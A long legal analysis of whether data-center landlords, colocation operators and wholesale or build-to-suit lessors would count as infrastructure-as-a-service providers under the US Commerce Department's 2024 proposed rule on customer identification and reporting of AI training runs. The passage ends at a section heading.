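# Colocation, wholesale leasing and build-to-suit data centers under the proposed US definition of infrastructure as a service

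## The 2024 proposed rule and who supplies what in a data center

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the supply of computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. The familiar example is cloud computing, in which a company pays Amazon or Microsoft by the hour to use its computers. On 29 January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that American IaaS providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report to the government when one trains a large AI model on their machines. The Department wrote the proposal for companies that rent out computers, but much AI training happens on chips housed in a building that belongs to someone other than the chips' owner.

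A Canadian AI company might buy 50,000 chips and install them in a Virginia data hall on a fifteen-year lease. The landlord supplies power, cooling and guards, but has no password to any of the machines. Its status as a cloud provider under the proposed rule depends on whether it provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", the core of the proposed definition. If it is a cloud provider, it would have to identify its tenant and report any large enough training run it knew of. Otherwise, no one in this arrangement is renting computers to anyone, and the run could go ahead without a report under this rule. Space, electricity and cooling do not look much like computing resources, but many landlords also sell network connections, and some provide much more.

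If the tenant in the example and all the individuals who own or control it are US persons, the provider would have nothing to verify or report.

### What the rule would require

The Customer Identification Program (CIP), a written know-your-customer procedure like the ones banks keep, would be a provider's most time-consuming duty. The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would require every US IaaS provider to write such a program, follow it, and certify it to the Department once a year. The provider would use it to determine which customers are foreign and verify their identities. A provider could win an exemption by showing the Secretary of Commerce that it already runs a sound program against abuse of its services, but the exemption would not cover the AI training reports.

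Cloud capacity is often resold, and the Commerce Department wanted identity checks to cover the customers of foreign resellers too. A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account with an American provider in order to resell its capacity. The provider would have to ensure that each foreign reseller maintains its own customer identification program (CIP), and end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knew that the reseller had not corrected identified failings. American resellers would count as providers and have the same duties.

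The Secretary could also impose "special measures" that ban or set conditions on IaaS accounts. A measure could cover a particular foreign person, or foreign persons in a whole jurisdiction, after the Secretary found that they use American IaaS for malicious cyber activity. It would last at most 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply.

Finally, a provider would have to file a training report on any transaction, by or for a foreign person, that leads or could lead to someone training a large AI model whose capabilities would help with malicious cyber activity. The report would be due within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. The proposed text contains no figure for "large". The Department left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules, which it could revise as the technology changed.

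Violators would face penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute under which presidents regulate foreign commerce during a declared emergency. The civil maximum is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the underlying transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Twice the transaction value is a small sum for a firm that rents out virtual servers by the month, but it could be $2 billion for a landlord with a billion-dollar lease, if a lease can be an IaaS transaction at all.

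### Two executive orders

The definition of an IaaS product predates the AI duties that came to depend on it. It comes from section 5 of Executive Order 13984, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them, and moved to new ones before investigators could serve legal papers. Foreign resellers made the hackers even harder to trace. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to propose, within 180 days, regulations on identity checks and special measures.

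The Department missed that date. On 24 September 2021 it published only an advance notice, a request for comment that comes before any draft text. That document, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), shares its title with both the order and the 2024 proposal. It drew 21 comments. Some commenters wanted the broadest possible definition of a provider, while others feared that a broad definition would cover companies that sell finished software or programming platforms over the internet. That dispute was about services that run on top of rented computers, and the Department's summary of the comments records no dispute about the buildings that house them.

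Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, added AI to the rulemaking. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose reporting requirements for AI training and 180 days to propose identity checks by foreign resellers (Federal Register, 2023). The Department included both in its January 2024 proposal, along with the remaining requirements of the 2021 order.

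The President also supplied a stopgap test for which models mattered. Until the Secretary set other conditions, a model would count if it met both of these:

- Its training required more than 10^26 operations.
- The training took place on a cluster of machines in a single data center, joined by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

At that peak of 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. The drafters described the computing cluster in some detail to identify which models were covered, but they didn't use that description to decide who should report. They gave that duty to the IaaS provider, and the Department kept the term's meaning from the 2021 order. A definition written for rented servers therefore had to cover training runs that can occupy a whole building.

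The Department of Commerce seems still to have been thinking of cloud companies in the ordinary sense. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that issued the proposal, uses "cloud infrastructure providers" as another name for the companies concerned. The Department also estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure is a core group of IaaS providers operating in the United States, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which, the Department conceded, probably resell no IaaS. Data-center landlords do not appear as a category even in the high estimate. This is limited evidence of what the Department expected, and neither the press release nor the estimate is regulatory text, so neither would count for much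 if the words of the definition pointed the other way.

### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The proposed rule appears to be pending but dormant. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA still listed the rule as proposed in a copy collected in March 2025. On 14 August 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce published its *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), a list of rules under development that covers the twelve months to the end of October 2026. The IaaS rule is not one of the three main actions that the Department's accompanying *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* lists for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which are a new framework of AI export controls, a process for adding products to the copper tariffs, and looser export controls on drones.

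That is good evidence that the rule is a low priority, but it does little to show that the Department has withdrawn it. The statement covers only the regulations the Department considers most important, and agencies can leave proposals untouched for years. No final rule or notice of withdrawal has come to light.

President Trump's revocation of Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 affected the Secretary's authority to issue the proposed rule. The emergency powers in IEEPA belong to the President, and the Secretary can use them only as far as the President has delegated them. Section 4.2 of the revoked order contained that delegation for the training reports and for the foreign-reseller checks in the form proposed. The revocation did not change the text of the proposed rule, which had no legal force.

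The case against relying on the 2021 order alone for the training reports looks stronger than the case for it. The measures in Order 13984 are identity checks, customer records and limits on accounts, and the President did not mention AI in it or ask providers to tell the government what a customer is running. The case for relying on it is that in section 7 the President gave the Secretary all the IEEPA powers needed for the order's purposes. One of those purposes is to deter foreign hackers from using American IaaS, and a foreigner who trains a hacking model on American servers is arguably such a hacker. A cautious Department would probably want a new order before making the reports final. The reseller checks have a stronger legal basis, since the White House had already asked in 2021 for procedures to identify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of IaaS products.

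Order 13984 still seems to be in force. It depends on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015 and that lapses unless the President renews it each year. President Trump renewed it on 24 March 2026, for a year from 1 April. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) lists the orders issued under the emergency, and it marks Order 14110 as revoked but has no such mark on Order 13984. The customer checks and the special measures are therefore still backed by an order, as is the definition of IaaS, which the Department took almost word for word from section 5. Whatever happens to the AI reports, any later rule under Order 13984 would start from the same definition and raise the same doubt about landlords.

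### The layers of a data center

Whether a landlord supplies computing resources depends on which layers of the data center it supplies, and each layer can have a different owner. The layers are as follows, from the ground up.

**Land and shell.** The plot, the walls and roof, the fences and guards, and the ducts through which fiber-optic cable enters.

**Power** includes the grid connection, the transformers, the batteries and generators for outages, and the wiring to each row of machines. **Cooling** includes the chillers, fans or liquid loops that remove heat. Data-center companies usually sell large blocks of capacity by the megawatt, because electricity tends to run out before floor space does.

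**Racks.** The steel frames that hold the machines, with their power strips and, for the hottest AI hardware, pipes for coolant.

**Chips and servers.** A server is a computer built to be mounted in a rack. An AI server holds several of the specialized chips that do the calculations for training AI models.

The **internal network** consists of the switches and cables that connect the servers to one another. During training, the chips constantly exchange partial results, and without a very fast internal network, a hall full of them could not work on one model. Separate lines connect the building to the outside world, and landlords often supply these while having no role in the internal network. The distinction matters because the definition includes the word "networks".

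**Operating system.** The basic software that controls a machine and lets other programs run on it.

The **workload** is what the customer does with all this. Here, that is the training run, including its data and the model it produces.

### Seven ways to divide them

In a virtual cloud, the provider uses software to split each physical machine into several virtual ones and rents them out, often by the hour or second. The customer chooses an operating system and sees nothing beneath it. A bare-metal server is a whole physical computer that the provider rents to one customer, with little or no provider software on it. The provider still owns the machine and replaces its broken parts.

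In colocation, the customer installs its own computers in a building it shares with other customers. It rents a few racks or a fenced-off cage and pays the operator, the company that runs the building, for space, power, cooling and connections. A wholesale lease is larger and longer. One tenant takes an entire data hall or building and installs its own computers, while the landlord runs the power and cooling.

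The landlord of a powered shell does much less, delivering a building with a power supply and network connections. The tenant installs its own cooling, electrical equipment and computers. The term "build-to-suit" describes how a building came about and doesn't specify who runs it. A developer builds a facility to one customer's design, then leases or sells it to that customer. If the developer sells it, the facility is hard to tell from a self-owned site, where the customer has bought or built everything itself.

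In the table, "supplier" means the company the customer contracts with, whether a cloud provider, an operator or a landlord. If a cell names only one party, that party both owns and runs the layer. The entries show the usual pattern, but some contracts differ.

| Layer | Virtual cloud | Bare metal | Colocation | Wholesale lease | Powered shell | Build-to-suit | Self-owned site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
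| Land and shell | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier owns; customer runs most of it | Supplier, or customer after a sale | Customer |
| Power and cooling | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier brings power to the building; customer owns and runs the rest | Either, by contract | Customer |
| Racks | Supplier | Supplier | Either | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
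| Chips and servers | Supplier | Supplier owns and repairs; customer has sole use | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Internal network | Supplier owns; customer sets up a virtual network on it | Supplier | Customer; supplier may run cables between cages | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Operating system | Customer, on top of the supplier's splitting software | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
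| Workload | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The provider supplies the chips and servers under bare metal, but the customer supplies them under colocation. The customer is therefore renting a computer in bare metal and the columns to its left, and at most space for one in colocation and the columns to its right. The Canadian company with its hall in Virginia is in the wholesale column, where the operating system is three rows away from anything its landlord owns.

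The two bottom rows of the table do little to distinguish a cloud customer from a tenant. Half of the proposed definition is the customer's freedom to install the software it chooses, but the customer runs the software in all seven columns. The distinction therefore depends almost entirely on what the supplier provides, which is shown in the middle of the table. There, a colocation operator may own the racks and some of the cabling, and a build-to-suit contract may have either party supply the power equipment.

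The same company can also be a customer in one contract and a supplier in another. Cloud providers lease many of the buildings they use. A provider may lease a hall wholesale, fill it with its own servers and rent those out to customers, and its landlord may not know who is using them. The definition therefore has to be applied to each contract separately rather than to the data center as a whole.

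## What the proposed definition of infrastructure as a service says

Whether the Virginia landlord would have any duties under the proposed rule depends on whether what it supplies is an "Infrastructure as a Service product". The related terms are easy to satisfy. In proposed section 7.301, the U.S. Department of Commerce defines a provider as a US person that offers such a product, an account as a formal business relationship to supply one, and a transaction as any transfer of value. The product must also be a US product, meaning that it is owned by a US person or operated on US territory. A fifteen-year lease of a hall in Virginia is clearly a formal business relationship, involves a transfer of value, and is on US territory.

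### The text, part by part

The definition runs to four sentences, and only the first sets conditions. It covers a product or service offered to a consumer, free trials included, that meets both of these:

- It "provides processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources".
- The consumer can use it to "deploy and run software that is not predefined", such as operating systems and applications.

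The resources in the list are joined by "or", so supplying one of them is enough. A company that supplies only storage could qualify if customers could run their own software with it. The catch-all at the end, "other fundamental computing resources", has no definition of its own. Lawyers usually read a phrase like that as limited to things of the same kind as the items before it, and processing, storage and networks are all functions of computing equipment. Memory would fit, but electricity is hard to call a computing resource because many other businesses depend on it just as much.

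The Department also does not define "predefined", the difficult word in the software condition. The natural reading is that software is not predefined if the provider has not decided in advance which programs the customer will run. Someone who rents a server can load almost any program onto it, while someone who uses an online spreadsheet gets only the provider's program.

According to the second sentence of the definition, the consumer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware" but does control the operating systems, storage and applications. "Typically" and "most" make this a description of the usual case, so a customer's control of all the hardware, or none of it, would not by itself determine whether the definition applies. A court would probably still give the sentence some weight, because it shows the arrangement the drafters had in mind, in which the provider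 controls the hardware and the customer controls the software.

The last two sentences list four kinds of product that the term includes:

- managed products, where the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance;
- unmanaged products, where the provider only has to keep the product available;
- virtualized products, which split one physical machine into several virtual computers that customers reach over the internet;
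- dedicated products, which give one person all the computing resources of a physical machine, as with a bare-metal server.

Under these inclusions, a supplier could not argue that its service falls outside the definition because it is unmanaged or dedicated to one customer. The inclusions do not seem to be separate routes into the definition, which matters most for unmanaged services. A colocation operator could fairly be described as keeping something available, but that thing must already be an IaaS product, so the inclusion cannot turn a building into one. The inclusion of dedicated machines has more practical effect on AI, because a large training run normally uses whole machines. Renting all of them to one customer would not exempt a provider.

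### What changed from the NIST definition

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) is clearly the source of the wording. It set out the standard American account of cloud services for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department. Mell and Grance wanted to help people compare services, and stated that they did not intend to constrain how anyone delivers them. The 2021 executive order used much of their description of IaaS, lightly edited, as a legal test, and the Department carried it into the proposed rule.

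| Element | Mell and Grance | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | The ability to "provision" resources | A product or service that "provides" resources |
| Resources | Processing, storage, networks "and other" fundamental computing resources | The same list, with "or other" |
| Software | "Arbitrary software" | Software "that is not predefined" |
| Control of equipment | Customer does not control the cloud infrastructure | Customer "typically" does not control "most" of the hardware |
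| Networking | Customer may control a few components, such as firewalls | No mention |
| A whole machine for one customer | No mention | Included |
| Five essential characteristics of a cloud | Required | No mention |

Most of the edits loosen the test a little, but the one in the last row is much larger. Mell and Grance require every kind of cloud service to have five characteristics. Customers can order capacity on demand without dealing with a person at the provider. They reach it over a network by standard means. The provider pools its resources among many customers and reassigns them as demand shifts. Capacity grows and shrinks quickly. The system meters what each customer uses.

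A wholesale lease would fail at least three of these characteristics. Lawyers and brokers negotiate it, one tenant has the hall to itself for years, and nobody can double the size of the hall within days. *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* (Simmon, 2018), NIST's guide to applying the definition, makes the exclusion even clearer. It reserves the words "as a service" for a computing capability that supports all five characteristics, and it distinguishes IaaS from the physical infrastructure underneath. The guide is fairly flexible about how a provider meets the standard. Staff may do manual work behind an automated ordering screen, and a system counts as pooled if it could serve several customers, even if it has only one. Even with this flexibility, a fifteen-year lease would not count as self-service.

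The question about landlords would hardly arise under NIST's definition. It arises under the proposed rule because the rule leaves out NIST's five characteristics. One could argue that they still apply, because "infrastructure as a service" is a trade term and carries its trade meaning. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Bond v. United States* (2014), when it refused to treat irritants that a woman had spread on a rival's door handle and mailbox as a "chemical weapon". The statutory definition was broad enough to cover them, but the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" counted against so wide a reading.

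The argument is weaker here for the five characteristics themselves. Whoever drafted the order almost certainly had the NIST text and did not copy that part. They also added dedicated machines, which fit badly with a requirement to pool resources. So the better reading is that a product can qualify without self-service or pooling. The ordinary meaning of the term could still help a landlord argue that renting out floor space is not IaaS, since few people in the trade would call it that.

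### The Department's explanations

In the preamble, the U.S. Department of Commerce explains the definition in three ways, and they do not all point in the same direction.

The preamble begins by describing IaaS products as letting customers run software and store data on servers "for rent or lease", without taking on the direct costs of maintaining and operating those servers. "Lease" here refers to servers, not data center space. A tenant that buys 50,000 chips and pays its own technicians to replace the broken ones leases no servers and still bears most of those costs. This description has more authority than the rest of the preamble because it closely follows the order that gives the Department its power. President Trump (2021), in *Executive Order 13984*, used nearly the same words in the opening finding that explains why the rules were needed.

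The Department then reads the definition more broadly, saying that it includes "all service offerings" in which the consumer does not manage or control the underlying hardware and instead contracts with a third party for access to it. This reading treats the definition's descriptive second sentence as a sufficient condition. It drops the words "typically" and "most", along with the requirement that the customer be able to run software of its own choosing. Taken literally, it would cover web-based email, whose users rely on hardware that another company controls, though the Department is very unlikely to have meant that. Even this broad reading gives little support to the argument that landlords are covered, because a tenant with its own servers manages and controls them. The lease would be covered only if the chillers and transformers counted as the "underlying hardware".

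Finally, the Department says the definition would include services such as content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website's material on servers near its visitors; proxy services, which relay a user's traffic so that it seems to come from somewhere else; and domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the numerical address that computers use. The definition would exclude domain name registration, in which a customer reserves a web address. The Department reasons that a registrar gives the customer no processing, storage, network or other fundamental computing resource.

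That reason is more informative than the example. The Department excludes registrars under the resource condition alone, without considering what software anyone can run. A website would be hard to find without a registered name, so being necessary to someone else's computing is evidently not enough to meet that condition. A landlord that supplied only a building could make the same argument with some force.

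The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members include cloud providers, web hosts and data centers, objected that none of the services the definition lists as included meets the Department's own software condition. Customers of a content delivery network choose what it stores, but they do not run programs on it in any meaningful sense. Users of a virtual private network, which the Department might regard as a proxy service, can choose little more than the location of the server. The Coalition argued that if storing and passing on a customer's code were enough to meet the condition, every email and messaging service would be IaaS.

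This objection seems right for the basic versions of these services. Some content delivery networks now let customers run small programs on their servers, and the definition is more likely to cover those networks. The Coalition also found the line between registration and resolution arbitrary, because companies often sell the two together. A registrar that the Department had expressly excluded might still be covered as a reseller.

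### How much a preamble counts

These explanations would not be legally binding, because they are in the preamble, which explains the regulation but does not have the force of law. If the two conflict, the regulation prevails. If the regulation is unclear, a court may treat the preamble as evidence of what the agency meant, as the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., did in *Wyoming Outdoor Council v. U.S. Forest Service* (1999).

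In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges may defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after they have tried all the usual tools of interpretation. The reading must also be reasonable, draw on the agency's expertise, and represent its considered official position.

By that standard, the inclusion of a plain content delivery network looks open to challenge, because the text requires that customers be able to run software and the Department ignores that requirement in its example. The preamble might carry more weight on the meaning of "networks" or "other fundamental computing resources", where the text is ambiguous. Even there, the Department has less freedom to interpret the text than most agencies, because it copied the definition from an executive order and cannot use a preamble to give itself more power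 than the President gave it.

The preamble also accompanies only a proposed rule. A final rule would come with a new preamble, in which the Department could drop any of these examples or add others. When the Department discussed the definition in 2024, it mentioned neither colocation nor data-center leases, so the existing preamble offers landlords some helpful reasoning but doesn't settle whether the definition covers either arrangement.

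### From 25 firms to 17,000

The U.S. Department of Commerce estimates that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure assumes that the core providers of IaaS sell everything directly, and the upper one assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the 2020 census figures might resell IaaS. The Department used the same number of core providers for both figures, so the whole range comes from uncertainty about who resells IaaS and doesn't measure how uncertain the definition is.

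The Internet Infrastructure Coalition considered that number implausibly low for such a broad definition. It proposed using a different census category, covering computing infrastructure, data processing, web hosting and related services, which had more than 17,000 entities in 2021. The category's description includes firms "primarily engaged in providing infrastructure for hosting or data processing services". Those words could describe a data-center landlord more easily than anything in section 7.301 could.

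The Coalition's figure probably overstates how many firms the text would reach, because the category includes companies that process other people's data with their own programs, and on the ordinary reading those programs are predefined. But 25 is also hard to defend, at least if the Department means what it wrote about proxies and name resolution. The Department put the total cost of compliance at up to $171.7 million a year, or about $93,000 for each of 1,837 firms. At the same average, 17,000 firms would pay about $1.6 billion a year.

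### Complaints about breadth and vagueness

The Department's proposed definition uses the same words as the 2021 order, issued three years earlier. Within two days of that order, the law firm Wiley Rein called the definition potentially sweeping in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), and doubted that it separated IaaS from finished software sold over the internet. The firm thought it might reach online storage, messaging and even some social media, depending on how the Department wrote the regulations.

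Much of the difficulty in interpreting the definition comes from the words "software" and "predefined". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition noted that a NIST security publication defines software very broadly, as computer programs and their associated data. It also reported that the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, had read the definition as covering web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. The Coalition warned that under this reading, anyone who wanted to start a blog would first have to go through an identity check. It rejected the Association's reading but thought the text did too little to rule it out, and that the threat of penalties would push cautious companies to adopt it. It asked the Department to define both words more precisely.

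BSA (2024), a trade association for the software industry, read the same text much more narrowly and asked the Department to confirm that reading by expressly excluding software as a service and platform as a service. Software as a service is a finished program that customers use over the internet. Platform as a service is a set of tools on which customers build and run applications, while the provider manages the operating system and the machines. BSA argued that both are predefined, that hackers have little use for them, and that uncertainty would put American companies at a disadvantage against European and Asian rivals.

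BSA's argument is strong for finished software. It is more doubtful for platforms, because their customers do deploy applications of their own, as Mell and Grance recognized when they put platforms in a separate category. Whether the proposed text covers platforms may depend on whether a customer must be able to install an operating system as well as applications, which the phrase "including operating systems and applications" leaves unclear. BSA's exclusion would therefore change the definition as well as clarify it, because its wording would exclude platforms sold primarily for the use of the provider's integrated tools, even where the provider also supplies the computers. A company that trained a large model with such tools might then not be using an IaaS product, even though the provider owned every chip. BSA also suggested that customers, not their providers, should file any AI training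 reports, which would avoid this problem.

CCIA, which represents technology and communications companies, objected to the Department's examples on legal grounds. Congress has barred the President from using IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute behind the rule, to regulate the flow of information and informational materials, whatever their format or medium. CCIA argued that the Department would be doing that indirectly by including content delivery networks, proxies and name resolution. The objection is much weaker when the rule is applied to a company that rents out servers. It could matter to an operator whose only arguable computing resource is a network connection, because a court that took the objection seriously would have a reason to read "networks" narrowly.

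Few of these complaints concern buildings. The law firm Wilson Sonsini came closest when it read the text as fairly narrow, mainly covering the largest cloud companies, some businesses that keep the internet running, and "certain data center operators". It did not specify which operators. Many companies that run data centers also rent out servers and would be covered for that reason, so the remark is weak evidence that a pure landlord would be covered. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition presumed that a "direct" provider owns and operates both the facilities and the equipment for processing, storage and networks, which suggests that a landlord with only the facilities would not be one.

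If leases did count, the other definitions would do little to limit the consequences. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, complained that a reportable transaction includes any use of a service that "could result" in the training of a large enough model, and that almost any purchase of computing capacity could lead to such training. It added that providers can usually see the amount and type of capacity a customer has, but not what the customer's models can do. A landlord would see less. It would know roughly how much electricity the tenant draws, and in a hall built for AI that amount would nearly always be consistent with a large training run.

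### The case for a broad reading

The U.S. Department of Commerce says it made the definition broad on purpose because foreign hackers can attack from many kinds of product. It refused to exempt small companies, arguing that attackers could use even a small one to reach the wider network. Hackers who rent servers under false names quickly find the supplier that asks the fewest questions, so every exclusion gives them another place to rent. The "or" in the list of resources, the catch-all that follows it, and the two qualifiers in the sentence about hardware could also support a broad reading.

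There is also an argument about AI that doesn't depend on how hackers behave. A model trained on a tenant's own chips is just as capable as one trained on rented chips, so if the government wants to know that the model exists, it should not matter who owns the hardware.

This is a good argument for writing a different definition, but a weaker one for stretching the existing one. The existing definition dates from 2021, when the concern was hackers who moved quickly between rented servers. A tenant with 50,000 chips installed in a Virginia data center can't move that way. BSA recommended separate rules for the 2021 order and the 2023 AI order, pointing out that the first was about misuse of American services while the second was largely about keeping track of legitimate training. The 2023 order has since been revoked, so only the 2021 purpose remains, and it gives little reason to include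 landlords.

### Three questions for each arrangement

A rented bare-metal server clearly meets the definition in section 7.301. The provider supplies processing and owns and repairs the machine, and the customer can install any software. Arrangements in which customers bring their own machines are harder to classify, and each raises three questions under the definition.

**What does the supplier provide?** It must provide processing, storage, networks or something else that counts as a fundamental computing resource. This question comes first because a supplier that provides none of these is outside the definition, regardless of the answers to the other questions.

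Who controls the hardware is evidence of whether an arrangement is infrastructure as a service, but it cannot settle the question alone because the definition includes the qualifiers "typically" and "most". The answer also depends on which hardware is meant, since a tenant may control every server in a hall but none of the cooling equipment.

Under the proposed definition, the supplier must provide a product "with which" the consumer can run software. In the narrower sense, a data center tenant runs software with its own servers, inside the landlord's building. In a broader sense, it also runs software with the landlord's power and cooling, since the servers would stop without them. But that broader sense would also include the electricity that the local utility sells to the landlord, and nobody has suggested that the utility is a cloud provider.

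## Colocation: the customer's own chips in someone else's building

A colocation customer owns its computers, so the operator could be an IaaS provider under the proposed definition only if something else it sells counts as a computing resource. Equinix (2025), one of the largest operators, advertises data centers, advanced cooling and interconnection (linking customers to one another and to outside networks). The payments company Block has deployed an NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD, a cluster of AI servers built to a standard design, in an Equinix building. Under the usual kind of contract, Block would own the cluster and Equinix would house it.

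The argument that colocation is not IaaS runs as follows:

1. The operator supplies space, power and cooling.
2. None of these is processing, storage, a network or another fundamental computing resource.
3. The processing and storage come from machines that the customer owns and controls.
4. The operator therefore provides nothing that meets the definition. It also falls outside the Department's looser explanation in the preamble, which is about hardware that the customer does not control.

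The argument works well for a customer that rents only a cage. But operators also sell many extras, and the argument fits some of them less well.

Other parts of the proposal also fit cloud companies better than colocation operators. The U.S. Department of Commerce would require a provider to obtain the internet addresses from which a foreign customer uses or administers its account, with the date and time of each access. A cloud company has that information in its logs, but a colocation customer logs in to its own servers, so the operator may know little more than who entered the building. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, expected most IaaS providers also to be "remote computing services", a category in federal privacy law for companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. That category easily covers Amazon's cloud but not the rental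 of a locked cage with a power supply.

### An empty cage

Suppose the operator rents out a cage with electricity and chilled water, and the customer buys its internet connection from someone else. The operator is then a provider only if power and cooling count as "other fundamental computing resources".

This reading is most plausible for AI hardware. In many new AI servers, coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips, and the chips would soon have to shut down if the pumps stopped. This makes the line between building and computer less clear than it was when data centers were cooled by blowing cold air into a room. The Commerce Department also uses "infrastructure" for this sort of equipment in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which advises chip exporters on spotting smugglers. One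 warning sign it lists is a data center that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure to run the chips, such as power, cooling capacity and physical space.

An operator that rents out power and cooling may not be selling infrastructure as a service, even if power and cooling are infrastructure. The proposed definition depends on the words "fundamental computing resources", and the guidance treats power and cooling as things a building needs before anyone can run computers in it, which is a reason to distinguish them from computing resources. The Department's treatment of domain registrars also suggests that a service does not meet the definition just because it is necessary to a customer's computing.

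The word "typically" loosens only the description of the customer, so the supplier must still provide processing, storage or a similar resource. A supporter of the broad reading could argue that if IaaS customers only typically lack control of the hardware, some must have it, and colocation customers might be among them. But the word leaves room for customers who control hardware that a provider supplied, such as a company that rents whole servers and also holds the key to their cage. Jones Day's client summary, *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Regulation of IaaS Providers* (2021), describes the definition in much the same way, with providers offering the computing resources, typically on hardware that their customers do not control.

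An empty cage is therefore very unlikely to be an IaaS product.

### A cage with network connections

Most customers need network connections, which operators commonly sell. A cross-connect is a cable that joins a customer's equipment to that of another customer or a telecommunications company in the same building. Internet transit carries the customer's traffic to and from the rest of the internet over the seller's routers. Some operators also run a large shared switch through which many customers exchange traffic.

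These services are harder to rule out than cooling, because the definition includes the word "networks". A cross-connect is still easy to rule out, because it is a single cable between equipment that belongs to other people, and it is more like the building's wiring than a network.

When an operator provides transit or a shared switch, it supplies the use of a network that it runs. The phrase "networks, or other fundamental computing resources" could plausibly mean only networks that form part of a computing service, such as the virtual network inside a cloud account, but a court could read it to include the operator's network.

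The operator has a better defense in the second half of the definition, which requires that the customer be able to run software of its choosing with the product. A transit customer runs its software on its own servers and uses the connection to let other people reach it. The customer may also send new software to its servers over the connection, which is deploying software with it in a loose sense, but in that sense anyone who installs an update over home broadband does the same.

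The preamble causes more trouble because the Department describes IaaS as including any service in which a customer contracts for access to hardware that it does not control, and a transit customer does not control the routers. The Department also counts proxy services and domain name resolution as IaaS. Companies that sell internet access often run a name-resolution server for their customers. On this view, an operator that included one with its transit would be offering IaaS even though the customer could not run programs on the server, and so would nearly every internet provider in the country.

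The Department does not seem to believe that providing a connection is enough to count as IaaS. It conceded that most of the telecommunications resellers in its high estimate probably resell no IaaS, even though their business is reselling connections. If a connection were enough, most of them would be covered, and the Department would also have had to count the carriers they buy from. A cost estimate does not define IaaS, but this one is hard to reconcile with the broad reading of "networks".

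Some newer services come closer to meeting the definition. Equinix sells Fabric Cloud Router, which Uber used to move 6.5 petabytes of data as part of connecting several clouds. A virtual router does use the operator's processing. The customer chooses where the traffic goes, but the routing program is the operator's, so on the ordinary reading the software is predefined. If an operator let customers load their own firewall or routing programs onto its machines, that product would probably fall under the definition, because the operator would be supplying processing and the customer would be choosing the software. A short menu of approved programs would be harder to classify, since the operator would have decided in advance what could run.

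The reading that excludes the operator is still stronger for a cage with ordinary internet transit, though by a smaller margin than for an empty cage. That reading depends on a court giving the software condition more weight than the Department did in its own examples.

### A cage with remote hands

Customers often have no staff in the building, so operators sell them technicians' time, a service known as "remote hands". The technicians unpack servers and bolt them into racks, plug in cables, replace failed drives, and switch frozen machines off and on.

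A colocation operator that replaces a customer's drive is doing maintenance, but the service is a "managed" product only if the operator is responsible for that work, which depends on the contract. When a technician carries out a customer's written request, the customer remains responsible for deciding what the system needs.

Even a contract that made the operator fully responsible would not resolve the main difficulty. A managed product must first be an IaaS product, and an operator that maintains processing power the customer already owns is not renting that power to the customer.

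The stronger reading is therefore that a cage with remote hands is not IaaS, even if the operator installs and reboots every server. The case is weaker if the operator also chooses the servers, sets up the operating systems, holds the administrator passwords and promises to keep the machines running, because the customer then does little more than a cloud customer would. The customer still owns the servers, and if that ownership is real, it should be enough to keep the arrangement outside the definition. But if the operator also paid for the machines and will take them back in three years, the sale starts to resemble a rental, and a regulator would be right to ask who really supplied the computers.

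An operator that lends a customer a spare server while repairing a broken one could also fall under the definition, because it would be supplying processing on which the customer could run anything it liked. This could apply even if the loan were free, since the definition includes complimentary offerings. A single loan made as a courtesy might not count as an "offering", but an operator that promised loan servers in its standard contract would have a weaker argument for that.

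Providing remote hands would also add to what an operator knows. Under the proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which the Department could infer from a company's willful avoidance of the facts. An operator whose technicians had mounted several thousand AI servers for a foreign customer could not easily claim not to know what they were for. This would matter only if the operator was a provider, but some operators would be providers because of something else they sell.

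### An operator that also rents out servers

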